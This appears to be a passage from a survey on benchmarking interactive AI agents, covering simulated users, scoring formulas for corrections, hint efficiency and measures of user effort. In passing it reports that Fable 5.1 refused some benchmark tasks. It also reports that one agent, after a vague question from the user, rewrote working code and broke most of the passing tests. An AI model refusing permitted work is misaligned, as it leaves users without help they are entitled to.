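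The next check is to rerun the whole benchmark with a simulated user from a different model family. Each simulator should run at least twice to separate the effect of the new simulator from ordinary variation between runs. If agents swap ranks, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did in SWE-Interact, the benchmark should report a tie or give both rankings.

Agreement between two simulators doesn't show that either behaves like a person. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the ranking holds. For a coding benchmark, a sample of only experts would miss novices, who abandon troubled sessions more often.

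A designer can test the grader by submitting work whose quality is already known. The reference solution and a correct solution written in a different way should pass, while a solution that ignores the user's correction should fail. After the real runs, people should review a sample of both passes and failures, with screenshots for web tasks. If language models do the grading, at least one should come from a model family that isn't being tested.

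Finally, scores need intervals that account for repeated runs of the same task. Two runs of one task are partly redundant, because an easy task tends to pass twice and a hard one to fail twice. If *p* is the share of runs that pass and *p*₂ the share of tasks on which both runs pass, the correlation between the two runs is:

ρ = (*p*₂ − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

For Opus 4.8 in SWE-Together, *p* is 0.63 and *p*₂ is 0.52, which gives a correlation of about 0.53. The benchmark's 218 runs therefore provide as much information as about 218 / (1 + 0.53), or 143, independent runs. This widens the 95% interval around the 63% score from about 6.4 points on either side to 7.9. The wider interval still covers only the variation between tasks and runs, not any error from the simulated user or the grader.

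## Scoring how efficiently a correction works

The resolve rate gives the same credit to an agent that fixes a bug after one message and an agent that needs seven, so several benchmarks also measure how much help the user gave and how much unnecessary work the agent did.

### A user whose style changes

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) tests coding agents on fixing bugs in conversation with a simulated user. It has 72 tasks from 42 repositories. Fifty contain a single issue and come from existing benchmarks. The other 22 contain two linked issues from a project's history, and the user mentions the second only after the agent has fixed the first.

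Each task has an information pool, a fixed file of things the user may say. It holds a clear and a vague description of the problem, and a correct and a wrong idea about its cause. If the agent asks a question, the user answers it. Otherwise, the user reports the most serious remaining problem and leaves edge cases until last.

The persona, which can change at every turn, affects how the user says this. Each of the eight personas combines a clear or vague description with no theory about the cause, a correct theory, or one of two kinds of mistaken theory. Suppose exported dates are a day early because the program converts the time zone twice. A clear user with no theory reports that the dates are a day early, while a vague user with a mistaken theory says the export looks off and blames the template. Some users with a mistaken theory drop it when the agent argues against it, and others insist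 until the agent produces evidence, such as a test result.

To make the changes realistic, Wu, Luo and colleagues labelled 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant and measured how developers moved between styles. They drew each task's sequence of personas in advance, so every agent meets the same sequence. Developers stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row in only 2.8% of the sessions that had at least five turns on one issue.

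### Two judges and a test run after every turn

The framework runs the task's tests after each turn. A judge model then writes the verdict and the user's next message, and a reviewer from another model family can rewrite both before they take effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 swap these roles between tasks. As reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of the decisions and Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%, so the two apply quite different standards.

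The judges can also give credit for correct work that the original tests reject. In one task, the tests called a battery function by its name in the reference solution, but the agent had named it differently. OpenAI had found the same fault in some of SWE-bench Verified's tests. In such cases, the judge can propose a rewritten test. It must pass on the agent's code and fail on the original code, and the reviewer must agree that it still checks the same behaviour. About half of these requests succeeded.

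Both judging models are also evaluated as agents. The tests limit how far a judge's verdict could favour its own model family, but the judge also writes the user's messages, and a clearer message could save an agent a turn.

### The length-discounted pass rate

UserSWE's main score for a task is:

score = (*K* + 1 − *k*) / *K* if all tests pass, otherwise 0

*K* is the turn limit, which is 5 for one-issue tasks and 8 for two-issue tasks. *k* is the weighted number of turns the agent used. A turn in which the agent edits code counts as 1, and one in which it only asks or discusses something counts as 0.5.

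In one session, the user wanted a date generator to return text. The agent's first version used a fixed format. The user asked for a choice of formats, then reported that calls using an argument named `pattern` still failed. The agent added the argument and passed on its third turn, for a score of (5 + 1 − 3) / 5 = 0.6. If the agent had asked the right question first and then solved the task in one edit, *k* would have been 1.5 and the score 0.9.

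If every turn includes an edit, the score equals the average of the success rates within one turn, two turns and so on up to *K* turns. This is the chance that the agent finishes in time for a user who is equally likely to give up after any number of turns from 1 to *K*.

### How the leader changes with the limit

The table shows six of the 11 agents, with the share of tasks each had solved by a given turn.

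| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 5 turns | 8 turns | Discounted score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 0.640 (0.553–0.722) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 0.593 (0.499–0.684) |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.569 (0.486–0.649) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 (0.481–0.639) |
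| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.1% | 40.3% | 51.4% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 0.537 (0.450–0.621) |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 51.4% | 56.9% | 0.391 (0.301–0.485) |

Fable 5.1 leads after one turn, Opus 5 leads from the second turn to the sixth, and GPT-6 Astra leads after the eighth turn. GPT-6 Astra ranks only ninth of the 11 agents after one turn, so a single-turn test would have badly underrated it. However, it finishes only one task ahead, with 59 solved against 58 for Opus 5 and Grok-4.6. Fable 5.1 refused some tasks, and these count as failures. First-turn scores cannot exceed 69.4%, because no agent can finish a two-issue task before the user mentions the second issue.

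The discounted score separates agents better than first-turn or final success does. In paired comparisons, Wu, Luo and colleagues found significant differences between 17 of the 55 pairs of agents on the discounted score, but between only 5 pairs on each of the other two measures.

The persona also affects the score. On the one-issue tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.66 with a user who was always clear and correct and 0.58 with the changing personas. Two of the other three agents in this comparison also scored lower with the changing personas, but Kimi K3 rose from 0.43 to 0.47.

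Turns are a poor measure of the agent's work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost about 4 yuan per task and Opus 5 about 170, but this difference doesn't affect the score. The score also deducts the same amount for every kind of message, so announcing a second issue lowers it as much as a correction does. The User Correction measure that Wu and colleagues use in SWE-Together leaves out such new requests.

### A fast agent or a thorough one

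Suppose the limit is eight turns. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks, always in turn 2, and agent B solves 80%, always in turn 5:

A: 0.5 × (8 + 1 − 2) / 8 = 0.44

B: 0.8 × (8 + 1 − 5) / 8 = 0.40

Agent A scores higher, but many users would prefer B. Every failure scores zero, whether the user gave up after one message or eight. If the user always continues to the eight-message limit on failed tasks, then over 100 tasks A takes 50 × 2 + 50 × 8 = 500 user messages and B takes 80 × 5 + 20 × 8 = 560. B needs 60 more messages but finishes 30 more tasks, so it averages 7 messages per finished task, compared with 10 for A.

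The choice changes if the user learns that A never succeeds after its second turn and so stops each task there. Agent A then needs only 200 turns for its 50 successes, or 4 turns per finished task. This would suit a developer who has many small bugs and can fix the ones A doesn't by hand. A patient user who can't fix those would probably still choose B. In Anthropic's data, a typical coding session had about four user turns, and anyone who stopped after four would get nothing from B.

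The limit also affects the ranking. The two agents tie when *K* is 9, but B leads by 0.60 to 0.47 when *K* is 16. A benchmark should therefore publish success at every turn, as UserSWE does, along with the number of turns users spent on failed tasks.

### How much the user has to reveal

A turn count also gives "the output looks wrong" the same weight as a message that identifies the faulty loop. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) presents PAIR-Bench, which measures how explicit the help has to be. The benchmark uses 440 incorrect Python programs of 15 to 80 lines from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

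The model first tries to repair the program without help. If some tests still fail, the benchmark groups related failures and sends a hint about the largest group. Hints have six levels:

1. The symptom, such as output that is too large.
2. The kind of input that causes it, such as duplicate values.
3. The information that the program fails to keep track of.
4. The suspicious part of the code.
5. The missing condition or idea.
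6. A direction for the repair, without any code.

When a hint fails, the next one is one level higher. After a success, the next group starts one level lower. The model gets up to three hints per group and ten in total. Each group scores 7 minus the level of the hint that worked, or 0 if the model never fixed it, and Hint Efficiency is the average over all groups. A model that fixes one group at level 1 and another at level 3 but never fixes a third scores (6 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 3.3.

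DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest Hint Efficiency, 4.79, and eventually repaired 99.3% of the programs. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest, 2.76, and repaired 72.0%. But models that needed less explicit hints didn't always repair more programs. GPT-4o-mini scored 3.80 and repaired 85.5%, while Qwen3 Coder scored 3.61 and repaired 90.9%.

The measure depends on the order of the problems. If a model uses up its three hints on the first group, the next group starts at level 3, where the best possible score is 4, even if a level 1 hint would have been enough.

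The most useful part of the study is a control in which two models could keep revising but got no hints:

| Model | First attempt | More attempts, no hints | More attempts with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.2% | 78.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 35.9% | 57.7% | 90.9% |

Extra attempts alone account for about 60% of Gemini's improvement and 40% of Qwen3 Coder's. Without the control for extra attempts, all of the improvement would have looked like the result of feedback. The shares could be quite different for newer models working in whole repositories.

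Controlling the hints also made the results more repeatable. Across three runs, the final repair rate had an average standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 1.46 when the content of the model's feedback was unrestricted.

### A plan at the start or help along the way

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for people to help an agent. Its 20 command-line tasks would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. In one, people gave the agent a plan before it started. In the other, the agent could ask for help up to three times, and people explained the next steps without writing code. In another condition, the agent had no human help but could try again after seeing the test results from its previous attempt.

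| Help | GPT-5.3-Codex: passed | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6: passed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Test results | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Plan at the start | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Help on request | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and help on request | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Help on request took about two and a half times as long as a plan, and raised the pass rate by 3.3 points for one model and not at all for the other. With only 20 tasks, chance could explain the 3.3 points. The plan therefore looks more efficient, but a full comparison would include the time people spent writing it. Many users also couldn't write a correct plan, because they don't know how the work should go.

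Neither condition tests unsolicited correction. Because the agent decides when to ask, an agent that doesn't notice its mistake gets no help with it.

### Waste and broken features

In SWE-DIVE, Brehme and colleagues propose two measures of an agent's work during a task. Waste is edits to files that a reference run did not change, plus any extra tokens. Regression is the number of pass-to-pass tests that the agent breaks. In their 11-task pilot, the agent broke at least one such test in two tasks when it had the full issue, and in four or five tasks, depending on the simulated user, when it worked with one.

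One case shows how a user's message can cause this. The agent was fixing a bug in the Astropy library, and its first change appears to be the same one-line fix that solved the task in the run without a user. The vague user then asked whether the fix handled every combination of models. The agent rewrote several functions, and 10 of 13 previously passing tests failed. UserSWE would miss this kind of harm because its sessions end as soon as the tests pass. Real users often have no such tests and may question work that is already correct.

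The file-based measure of waste would have missed it too, since the whole rewrite was in the right file. A count of changed lines, like the one in SWE-Interact, would have shown it.

Le and colleagues measure the share of all tests that each revision breaks, which averaged 1.7% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 9.8% for Gemma 3 27B. They also record how often the overall pass rate falls, which happened after 28% of Llama 3.3 70B's revisions. A revision that fixes five tests and breaks five others counts as damage only under the first measure, because the pass rate stays the same.

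In LongCLI-Bench, an extra round of self-correction had mixed effects. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept all existing features working fell from 95% to 90% between the second and third rounds, while GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 95% to 100%. Each change is equivalent to one task.

### The effect of one correction

None of these scores measures what a single correction achieved. Users mostly correct runs that are going badly, so comparing corrected and uncorrected runs would make corrections look harmful. Comparing the work before and after the user's feedback would overstate their benefit. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that quality rose from 37.0 to 62.8 between the first and last versions that GPT-5.6 Sol delivered in SWE-Together. Part of that rise may come from requirements that the user mentioned only after the first version, and part from improvements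 the agent would have made with more time.

A fairer comparison continues the same run with and without the message. InterruptBench's paired outcomes come close, but each comes from a single pair of runs. Other research has already compared different continuations from the same point. *FACT* (2026) restores one saved workspace, tries three different actions from it and lets the same model continue after each. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) replays a search agent's run up to a chosen step, removes one document from the results and attributes any later difference in the agent's behavior to that document. That attribution is safe only if the model always responds the same way to the same input. Otherwise, the researcher has to run each version several times.

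Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid branching by randomising the intervention. Each time an agent proposes a tool call, such as a database change, the equivalent of a coin toss decides whether a second model reviews it first. The effect of a review at a given point is:

effect = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *h*]

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, *Y*(1) is the final result with a review at this point, and *Y*(0) is the final result without one. A single run provides only one of the two results, but assigning reviews at random makes the reviewed and unreviewed points comparable on average.

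The average effect can hide useful interventions. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing all calls involving time or calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing only the calls that build a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The researchers examined 49 groups of calls without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some apparent effects are probably due to chance. The reviewer could replace the agent's action, so the results don't show how well an agent acts on criticism.

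### Early and late messages

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. The table shows the share of tasks with unclear goals that were solved at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests short sequences of tool calls.

| When the agent learns the goal | MCP-Atlas | SWE-bench Pro |
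|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run. That fits the results on MCP-Atlas but not on SWE-bench Pro, where even the latest message raised success from 46% to 71%. Code is easy to rewrite, which may explain the difference. Some of the SWE-bench Pro runs were also so short that all five messages arrived at the same action, which flattens the curve. Each column has only about 20 combinations of task and model, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

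Agents did more unnecessary work when messages came later. On SWE-bench Pro, the number of actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0.7 with the earliest message to 10.4 with the latest.

These messages are clarifications. For a correction, the time since the mistake may matter more than the share of the run completed.

### Whether the mistake comes back

A correction is more useful if the user doesn't have to repeat it. Zhou and colleagues used simulated users to correct agents on a set of learning tasks, then froze each agent's memory and gave it new tasks with no further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one of the user's preferences in 100% of rounds with no long-term memory, 93.0% with a standard memory system called Mem0, and 39.2% with TellOnce, which turns corrections into rules and checks the agent's work against them. Task scores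 hardly differed, so they wouldn't have revealed these violations.

Mistakes can also return within a run. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models repeated a failed tool call exactly in 19% of cases after the call and its error message appeared in their history, compared with 0% before. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call, regardless of what the message said. A user who quotes the faulty code in a correction might cause the same problem, though the study didn't test user messages.

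### A paired test

A benchmark could measure all three missing quantities by branching runs at the moment of correction:

1. Run an agent until the simulated user, following a fixed rule, would object. Save the conversation and the state of the website or repository.
2. Continue from that point several times under each of four conditions: the correction immediately, the same correction 20 steps later, a neutral message such as "please check your work", and no message.
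3. Grade every continuation with the same verifier. Check separately whether the agent fixed the mistake and whether it broke anything else.
4. Where the agent applied the correction, make a later request that involves the same rule, without a reminder.

Suppose the success rates are 60% with an immediate correction, 45% with a late one, 30% with the neutral message and 20% with none. The immediate correction then raises the success rate by 60 − 20 = 40 points. Of these, 10 come from telling the agent to look again and 30 from the content of the correction. Delaying the correction lowers the success rate by 15 points. The recurrence rate is the share of runs in step 4 that repeat the mistake.

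If the agent has already stopped when the user objects, the run with no message is just the finished work, so the run with the neutral message is the better comparison. In the late condition, some agents will fix the mistake before the correction is due. The simulated user should then stay silent, but the score must still include those runs. Excluding them would leave only the harder cases and make late corrections look worse than they are.

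Dividing the gain by the number of extra steps gives a misleading efficiency score when a correction shortens the run, as often happened in InterruptBench. The best corrections, which improve the result and save steps, would then get a negative score. Reporting the gain next to the number of messages, steps and broken tests avoids this problem.

Agents also make different mistakes, so one agent may receive easier corrections than another. A second version of the test could start every agent from the same faulty state, such as a repository with a planted error. That would make the comparison fairer, but an agent may abandon a planted error more readily than one it made itself.

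The test would need many runs. Suppose success rates are near 50% and the effect of a correction varies between saved points with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 100 saved points and one continuation per condition, the 95% interval would extend about 15 percentage points on either side of the average effect. Running five continuations per condition would reduce that to about 9. Using 300 saved points with one continuation per condition would give about the same precision with fewer continuations, but the designer would have to find three times as many mistakes.

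## Measuring the user's time and attention

Turn counts omit most of the time and attention a user spends on a correction, because much of the work happens before and after the message. To measure that work, a benchmark must record what the user did while the agent worked, how they found the mistake, and how long they took to return to what they had been doing.

### Seven parts of user effort

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add an export function and checks on it now and then while answering email. When it finishes, she opens the exported file, sees that some orders are missing and traces the fault to a time-zone conversion. She writes two lines to the agent, waits, runs the export again and goes back to her email. Most benchmarks would count only the two lines she wrote, not the time and attention she spent checking on the agent, finding the fault, waiting and rerunning the export.

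| Part of the effort | Log data that could stand in for it | Where that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the agent | Time with the agent's window in focus | The user may look away from an open window, or glance at one without clicking on it |
| Noticing an error | Time from the mistake to the objection | The gap includes time spent on other things, and an error that nobody notices has no end point |
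| Working out its cause | Files opened and commands run before the correction | Thinking leaves no trace, and the user may open a file for another reason |
| Writing the correction | Typing time or message length | A short message can take long thought, and some users edit the code instead |
| Waiting | The agent's running time after the correction | The user may be doing other useful work |
| Checking the repair | Tests run and changes opened after the agent stops | The user may check in a program that isn't logged |
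| Returning to other work | Time until the first action in another program | Typing can resume long before concentration does |

Silent stretches in a log are especially hard to interpret. If ten minutes pass between the agent's last action and the user's next message, the user may have been reading closely or taking a break.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) used screen recordings to study how ten experienced developers worked with GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase. The researchers divided each session into 14 non-overlapping activities, so every minute counts once. Watching the agent run, reviewing its changes, reading its replies and being idle are separate activities. The recordings don't show why a developer did something. Someone looking at source code may be hunting for a bug or learning how the program works, so the researchers report that time without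 interpreting it.

Labelling recordings is slow, and some turn out to be unusable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers labelled 143 hours of video by hand, with separate categories for waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They kept only 84 hours, partly because the length of some recordings differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. Asking people how long they spent is also unreliable, since developers in that trial were 19% slower with AI but believed they were 20% faster. The tools have changed a lot since then, but there is little reason to think that people have become better at estimating their own time.

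When researchers have timed prompt writing and response review separately, writing has often taken less time. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) reports that participants spent an average of 5.9 minutes writing about eight prompts and 11.7 minutes reviewing the assistant's responses. This two-to-one ratio may not hold for other developers, since reviewing code with a screen reader may take longer than scanning it by eye.

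### Work outside the chat window

Much of the user's checking and repair does not appear in the agent's log. Hayati and colleagues made 115 hours of recordings for KOLAB, and the timestamps show how long this work can take. The architect who rebuilt part of Claude's floor plan spent 78 seconds uploading the existing plan and asking for a layout, then over 14 minutes on the rebuilding, which a chat log would not show.

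Counting user messages can understate how much of the user's time a failed request wastes. A video producer took about two and a half minutes to request a clip from Kling AI, and the clip took another minute and a half to generate. The producer then needed only 49 seconds to find the audio unusable and give up, with no credits left for another attempt.

In KOLAB, sessions in which people did more of their own work while the agent was running received slightly lower collaboration ratings (correlation −0.24). Hayati and colleagues suggest that parallel work takes extra effort to coordinate, but people may equally have started something else because the agent was slow or disappointing. Either way, a benchmark shouldn't assume that waiting is harmless whenever the user has other things to do.

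Users can wait a long time for an agent to finish a turn. In SWE-chat's April data, Baumann and colleagues found that agents worked for an average of 6.3 minutes after a prompt to write code and 3.5 minutes after one to review or test it. A few very long turns raise these averages far above the length of a typical turn.

### Watching without acting

In the browser study by Guo and colleagues, participants spent 23.9 seconds acting on each standard task, while the agent worked for 93.1 seconds. The 23.9 seconds exclude the time participants spent following the agent so they could step in at the right moment, which nobody timed separately. If they watched the whole time, each task took 117 seconds of their attention, almost five times as long as they spent acting. If they looked away for half of the agent's run, it took about 70 seconds.

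Even 117 seconds leaves out some of the effort. At the reported averages, 20 tasks would take about 34 minutes, but participants needed 60 to 90 minutes for the whole procedure. Part of the difference is administrative work, such as downloading logs. Participants could also attempt a task up to three times, and the dataset keeps only one attempt, so it omits the time spent on abandoned runs. Participants gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 7, close to neutral, when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone.

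Developers appear to watch agents less. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely followed an agent in real time. They gave it small tasks and glanced at its work or reviewed the result, which shifts their effort from watching the agent to noticing problems.

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured users' time and attention under controlled conditions. Thirty people solved arithmetic problems for eight minutes at a time while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet, with two deliberate mistakes in each column. Participants earned 3 points for each correct entry and lost 12 for each wrong one, so checking was worthwhile. They supervised the agent through an ordinary chat, a chat with a small text display beside their main work, or Sidekick, which adds colour-coded warnings, screenshots and spoken summaries.

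| | Chat | Chat and text display | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds watching the agent per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

Sidekick's users left about half as many errors as chat users, while the differences in switching, watching time and workload could be due to chance. A workload questionnaire alone would therefore not have shown the difference in errors. Participants who did both tasks without an agent rated their workload at 63.8, so supervising an agent was still easier than doing both tasks alone.

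The watching times, however, leave out some of the user's attention. The software recorded only which window was in focus, so it missed glances at the display beside the arithmetic problems and time spent listening to Sidekick's spoken summaries. Sidekick's true monitoring time is probably higher than the table shows, which is the first failure in the list of stand-ins above.

### Errors that nobody finds

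Attention doesn't guarantee that a person finds the mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, or code with a silent defect that passed them. The researchers tracked eye movements, heart rate and every interaction with the agent. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects, and many were highly confident in their verdict. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

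A log of such a session would show a user who reviewed the work, ran some tests and had no complaints. The agent would look easy to supervise by any count of messages or minutes. Measures of effort therefore mean little unless the benchmark also reports how many errors the user missed.

In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. Summaries were shorter but could hide the error. Participants had a browser, and many checked the agent's answer by doing the task themselves. This is reliable, but it takes as much of the user's time and attention as working without an agent.

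### When fewer corrections cost more time

An agent that needs more corrections can take less of the user's time, as in the following example with invented figures. Two agents build the same export function. Agent A makes four mistakes, each of which produces an error message. Agent B makes one, which drops orders placed near midnight in certain time zones. The user knows from experience that A's mistakes always produce error messages and that B's don't.

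| Minutes of the user's time | Agent A, 4 corrections | Agent B, 1 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | 3 | 3 |
| Noticing the errors | 2 | 15 |
| Working out the causes | 4 | 12 |
| Writing the corrections | 4 | 2 |
| Waiting | 4 | 1 |
| Checking the repairs | 4 | 6 |
| Returning to other work | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 40 |

Agent B needs a quarter as many corrections as Agent A but takes 60% more of the user's time. B would win on User Correction, the measure in SWE-Together, and on the number of turns. It would lose only if the benchmark counted the 27 minutes the user spent finding and diagnosing the fault. The two agents would tie if those 27 minutes fell to 12, which could happen if B listed the cases it hadn't tested.

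The result also depends on what the user believes. Someone who didn't know that A's mistakes are always visible would spend the same 15 minutes searching its work for hidden mistakes, and both totals would be 40. Someone who didn't search B's work at all would spend three minutes and deliver a faulty export. Because that session would have no corrections and hardly any effort, it would look like the best one.

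Real systems with nearly equal accuracy can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 points when they worked alone. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, about a third more for the first. The share of work reviewed is closer to effort than accuracy is, but it counts a two-minute review the same as a two-hour one.

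### Tokens as a measure of cost

Tokens are the easiest thing to count, because every log contains them. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, define the cost of a session as:

*C* = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

User tokens stand for the effort of writing and agent tokens for the effort of reading, with half the weight because people read faster than they write. A session with 200 user tokens and 1,000 agent tokens costs 200 + 500 = 700. The researchers then combine cost with the quality of the result:

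productivity = *z*(*Q*) − *z*(*C*)

*Q* is a language model's score for the finished work, from 1 to 5. The function *z* converts each value into the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A session one standard deviation above average in quality and half a standard deviation below average in cost scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The data cover 184 sessions of travel planning, data analysis and writing about related research, plus 42 in which students analysed chat data and drew a chart. Among the travel plans with the top quality score, measured user effort ranged from 854 to 60,324, about a 70-fold difference. Some of that range may reflect longer or more complicated trips rather than wasted conversation. The five-point quality scale is also coarse enough that rather different plans can get the same score.

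The amount of conversation correlated positively with quality for related research (0.55) and negatively for the charts (−0.48). A fixed penalty per message would therefore unfairly lower agents' scores on tasks where discussion improves the work.

Users' ratings didn't reliably reflect how much time and attention they spent. Among sessions of similar quality, satisfaction was the only one of six ratings that clearly fell as users spent more time and attention (a correlation of −0.24). Confidence in the charts rose (0.41), perhaps because people trust work they have put effort into.

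Imai and colleagues also conclude that the agent does more of the clarifying in productive sessions. Probing questions made up 44% of agent turns in the most productive quarter of sessions and 27% in the least productive. But agents asked 1.81 questions per session in both groups. The share was higher in the productive sessions because they were shorter, and their shortness is part of why they counted as productive. Users in the least productive group made more repairs (0.83 per session against 0.22), but longer sessions also give users more chances to make them. An experiment in which some agents are told to ask questions early could settle whether doing so makes sessions more productive.

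Imai and colleagues acknowledge that token counts don't directly measure cognitive load, attention, frustration, multitasking or the effort of judging whether an answer is correct. Their rankings of sessions changed little when they used other weights or counted turns instead of tokens. This gives only limited support for their measure, because all the rankings share the same quality scores and every alternative is another count from the same log. None of these counts would include the 20 minutes a user spent finding a bug before writing "the totals are wrong".

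The formula suits coding agents less well than chat because few users read everything an agent writes while it works. In SWE-Together, Claude Opus 4.8 needed slightly fewer corrections than GPT-5.5 but wrote more than twice as much, so under the formula it would look far more demanding for the user. A better version would count only the text and code that the user opened.

Baumann and colleagues instead report efficiency per 100 lines of committed code. This measure counts only code the user kept, but it favours an agent that writes 300 lines where 100 would do.

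### The cost of being asked

An agent can reduce corrections by asking questions, but the user then spends some of the saved effort answering them. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three drawbacks of asking. A question interrupts the user, who has to leave other work and return to it. It also delays the task, because the agent stops until the answer comes. Too many questions erode the user's trust. Logs can show the delay, but the interruption is visible only if the study also records the user's other work. Lost trust may appear weeks later, when the user stops delegating or approves everything without reading.

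An ideal agent would ask a question when the expected benefit outweighs the time and attention it takes from the user. Suppose an answer raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, and a failed task wastes 20 minutes of the user's time. The answer then saves the user an expected 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, so the question is worth asking if it takes three minutes of their time, but not if it breaks their concentration and takes ten.

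Pu and colleagues removed information from existing tasks, let agents ask a simulated user for it, and reported the gain in success per question. On the tool-use suite MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from asking. GPT-5.2 asked far more often, so it gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5.

To see whether agents take the user's time into account, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 how available the user was. The gain here is the increase in the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed.

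| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent asked fewer questions when the user was busy. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, and the 142 additional questions it asked when the user was waiting added about 0.06 each. An average gain per question hides this decline, but a user deciding how many questions to tolerate would care about the gain from the last ones.

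The agent's instructions in this test described the user as busy, but the simulated user answered at once, lost no concentration and never grew annoyed. Pu and colleagues say that they don't quantify the burden of interaction, and they leave measuring it in minutes for later work.

### Whether a simulated user can measure effort

A benchmark with a simulated user can count the user's messages, words and inspection commands, but these counts describe the behavior of the model playing the user. In SWE-Interact, for example, GPT-5.5 inspected the same agent's code far more often than Opus 4.7 did when each played the user. A language model also reads a long patch in seconds and has no other work to return to. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes a study of four software engineers whose engagement fell as a task went on, and a simulated user doesn't disengage like this unless someone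 programs it to.

The same 2026 paper cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-use agents. In that comparison, the supervision method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them. A simulation that counts only corrections would miss such a difference.

Simulation may do better at ranking tasks than at measuring minutes. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, gave 84 tasks in 15 text-based terminal programs to six experienced people and to an agent restricted to the keyboard. They compared the two on each task:

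| Measure for people | Measure for the agent | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | Share of runs that succeed | 0.35 (−0.03 to 0.57) |
| Time to finish | Reasoning tokens | 0.62 (0.20 to 0.75) |
| Keys pressed | Keys pressed | 0.77 (0.46 to 0.88) |

Tasks that took people longer also tended to take the agent more reasoning. The paper concludes that this correlation is stronger than the one between human and agent success rates. However, the intervals for the two correlations overlap, and the success rates are noisy because they are based on six attempts by people and three runs by the agent. This noise lowers the measured correlation between them.

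The rankings also don't show how long a particular person needs. On the same set of tasks, the fastest participant averaged 32 seconds per task and the slowest 206. The participants were operating programs themselves, and none of them had to find a mistake in an agent's work, which is the part of supervision that counts of tokens and keystrokes measure worst.

Language models can't yet accurately judge real users' satisfaction from recordings. In KOLAB, GPT-6's predictions of professionals' satisfaction had a correlation of 0.38 with the actual ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had a correlation of 0.08. Always guessing the most common rating gave a smaller average error than any of the models' predictions.

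### A small human study beside a large simulated one

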